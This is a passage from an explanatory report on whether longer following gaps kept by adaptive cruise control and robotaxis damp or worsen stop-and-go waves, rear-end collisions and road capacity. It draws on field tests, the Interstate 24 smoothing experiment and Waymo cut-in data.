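| 0.8 s | 2.6 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.8 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0.7 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2.2 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

At a 1.5-second gap, the cars damp this disturbance but slightly amplify much slower disturbances. A stronger controller could be stable at a shorter gap. Real cars also take time to sense the change and apply the brakes, so they need a longer gap.

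Commercial adaptive cruise control has mostly failed this test. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles, with the system on in the following car. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found all seven string unstable. They confirmed the result for one widely sold car by driving a line of identical vehicles. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) reached the same conclusion for another commercial system.

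The survey in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) describes one set of tests in which every vehicle was unstable at every setting, and another in which short time gaps were unstable but longer ones promoted stability. Both results are consistent with the formula, because a longer gap always weakens the growth of disturbances, but in a car that responds slowly even the longest setting may be too short to stop it.

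These tests involved driver assistance, and a robotaxi with better sensors and its own software may behave differently. A long gap does not guarantee smooth traffic either. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* concluded that the extra space automated cars keep when leaving junctions contributed to larger disturbances among the vehicles behind. A car that hesitates before pulling away also disturbs the traffic behind it, however large the gap in front.

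### Smoothing traffic with a few cars

A single car can end a stop-and-go wave if it is driven for that purpose. In the experiments for *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 or 22 cars drove around a single-lane circle 260 m long. The drivers had no special training, and nothing on the track gave them a reason to stop. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that a wave still formed, and that after about 90 seconds all the cars were speeding up and braking in turn.

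One car then began driving in a way meant to damp the wave, and the other cars' speeds evened out. When it went back to ordinary human driving, the wave returned. In some runs a trained person controlled the damping car instead of a computer, so the benefit came from the style of driving. A driver can damp a wave by holding a steady speed and letting the gap ahead grow and shrink, instead of copying each speed change of the car in front.

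The damping car was one of 21, or about 5 percent of traffic, but damping a wave is easier on a circular track. Nobody could overtake or pull into the gap, and the car met the same wave again on every lap.

The largest test on an open road took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) covers the morning rush hour of 16 November 2022, when researchers put 100 cars with experimental speed controllers into ordinary traffic on a 9.3 km stretch. They expected these cars to make up 1 to 3 percent of vehicles. Roadside cameras on poles recorded every vehicle's path, and the researchers measured how much speeds varied. According to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers.

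Less braking should mean fewer rear-end collisions, but the test was far too short to show it. More than 150,000 vehicles use the road each day, and together they travel about 870,000 miles on that stretch. Goodall calculated a rate of 1.5 struck vehicles per million miles for interstates and similar roads. At that rate, the expected number of rear-end collisions on the stretch is between one and two a day, including minor ones that nobody reports, and well below one in a single rush hour.

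Robotaxis have not tried to smooth traffic in this way, and they currently cannot do so on California freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and resumed at the end of July. On 17 November the state ordered it off freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

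### Do cut-ins cancel the benefit?

Well before robotaxis existed, engineers worried about drivers pulling into longer gaps. Davis's *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow*, written when only some luxury cars had adaptive cruise control, cited an analysis of unwanted cut-ins ahead of such cars.

Alhuraish and colleagues found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car in 25,906 recorded clips of 9.1 seconds each, or about 11 per hour of driving. That rate is probably too high for ordinary trips, because Waymo chose the clips for their interactions. In 68 percent of these cut-ins, the merging car entered less than 10 m ahead of the Waymo car, compared with 52 percent for merges in front of human drivers. However, the cars merging ahead of the Waymo car were usually pulling away.

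Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles allow at least 2 m more room when a car in the next lane might merge. At 45 km/h, that adds 0.16 seconds to the gap. This would soften the braking after a merge but also leave a slightly larger space for the next driver to enter.

Cut-ins do not need a separate deduction from the model's results. If a driver cuts in and the robotaxi hits that car, the collision is part of s. If the robotaxi brakes for the merging car and the driver behind hits the robotaxi, it is part of k. The ratios come from robotaxis that other drivers were already cutting off, and k + s was still well below 2. Cut-ins would reduce the benefit further only if they became more frequent or more abrupt as the share grew, for instance because more drivers learned that robotaxis give way. They could also cause collisions between other vehicles, which neither ratio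 counts.

### Lost road capacity

The model also leaves out the road space that longer gaps take up. The next table extends the earlier calculation of lane capacity at 30 m/s to mixed traffic, assuming that human drivers keep a time gap of 1.42 seconds and that all vehicles stay in one lane.

| Automated share | Capacity if automated vehicles keep 1.0 s | Capacity if they keep 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
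| 0% | 2,270 vehicles an hour | 2,270 vehicles an hour |
| 10% | 2,330 (+3%) | 2,190 (−4%) |
| 50% | 2,610 (+15%) | 1,920 (−15%) |

The capacity lost to longer following distances matters only when the road is nearly full. In rush hour, a 4 percent loss can be enough to start a queue, and drivers can run into the stationary vehicles in it.

In cities, junctions usually limit traffic flow more than the lanes between them do. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* found that automated cars left larger gaps when leaving junctions, which reduced the number of vehicles that got through. Suppose a queue at a green light normally releases one car every two seconds, and one car in ten takes an extra second. A 30-second green then lets through about 14.3 cars instead of 15. At a busy junction, the cars that don't get through have to stop again at the next red light, which creates another chance of a rear-end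 collision.

Longer gaps can cause collisions by lengthening queues and prevent them by damping stop-and-go waves. Which effect is larger depends on how full the road is. A city could measure both by comparing crashes per vehicle, speeds and queue lengths on similar streets with many and few robotaxis. It would have to count every rear-end collision on those streets, because the extra collisions in a longer queue would mostly be between two human drivers.
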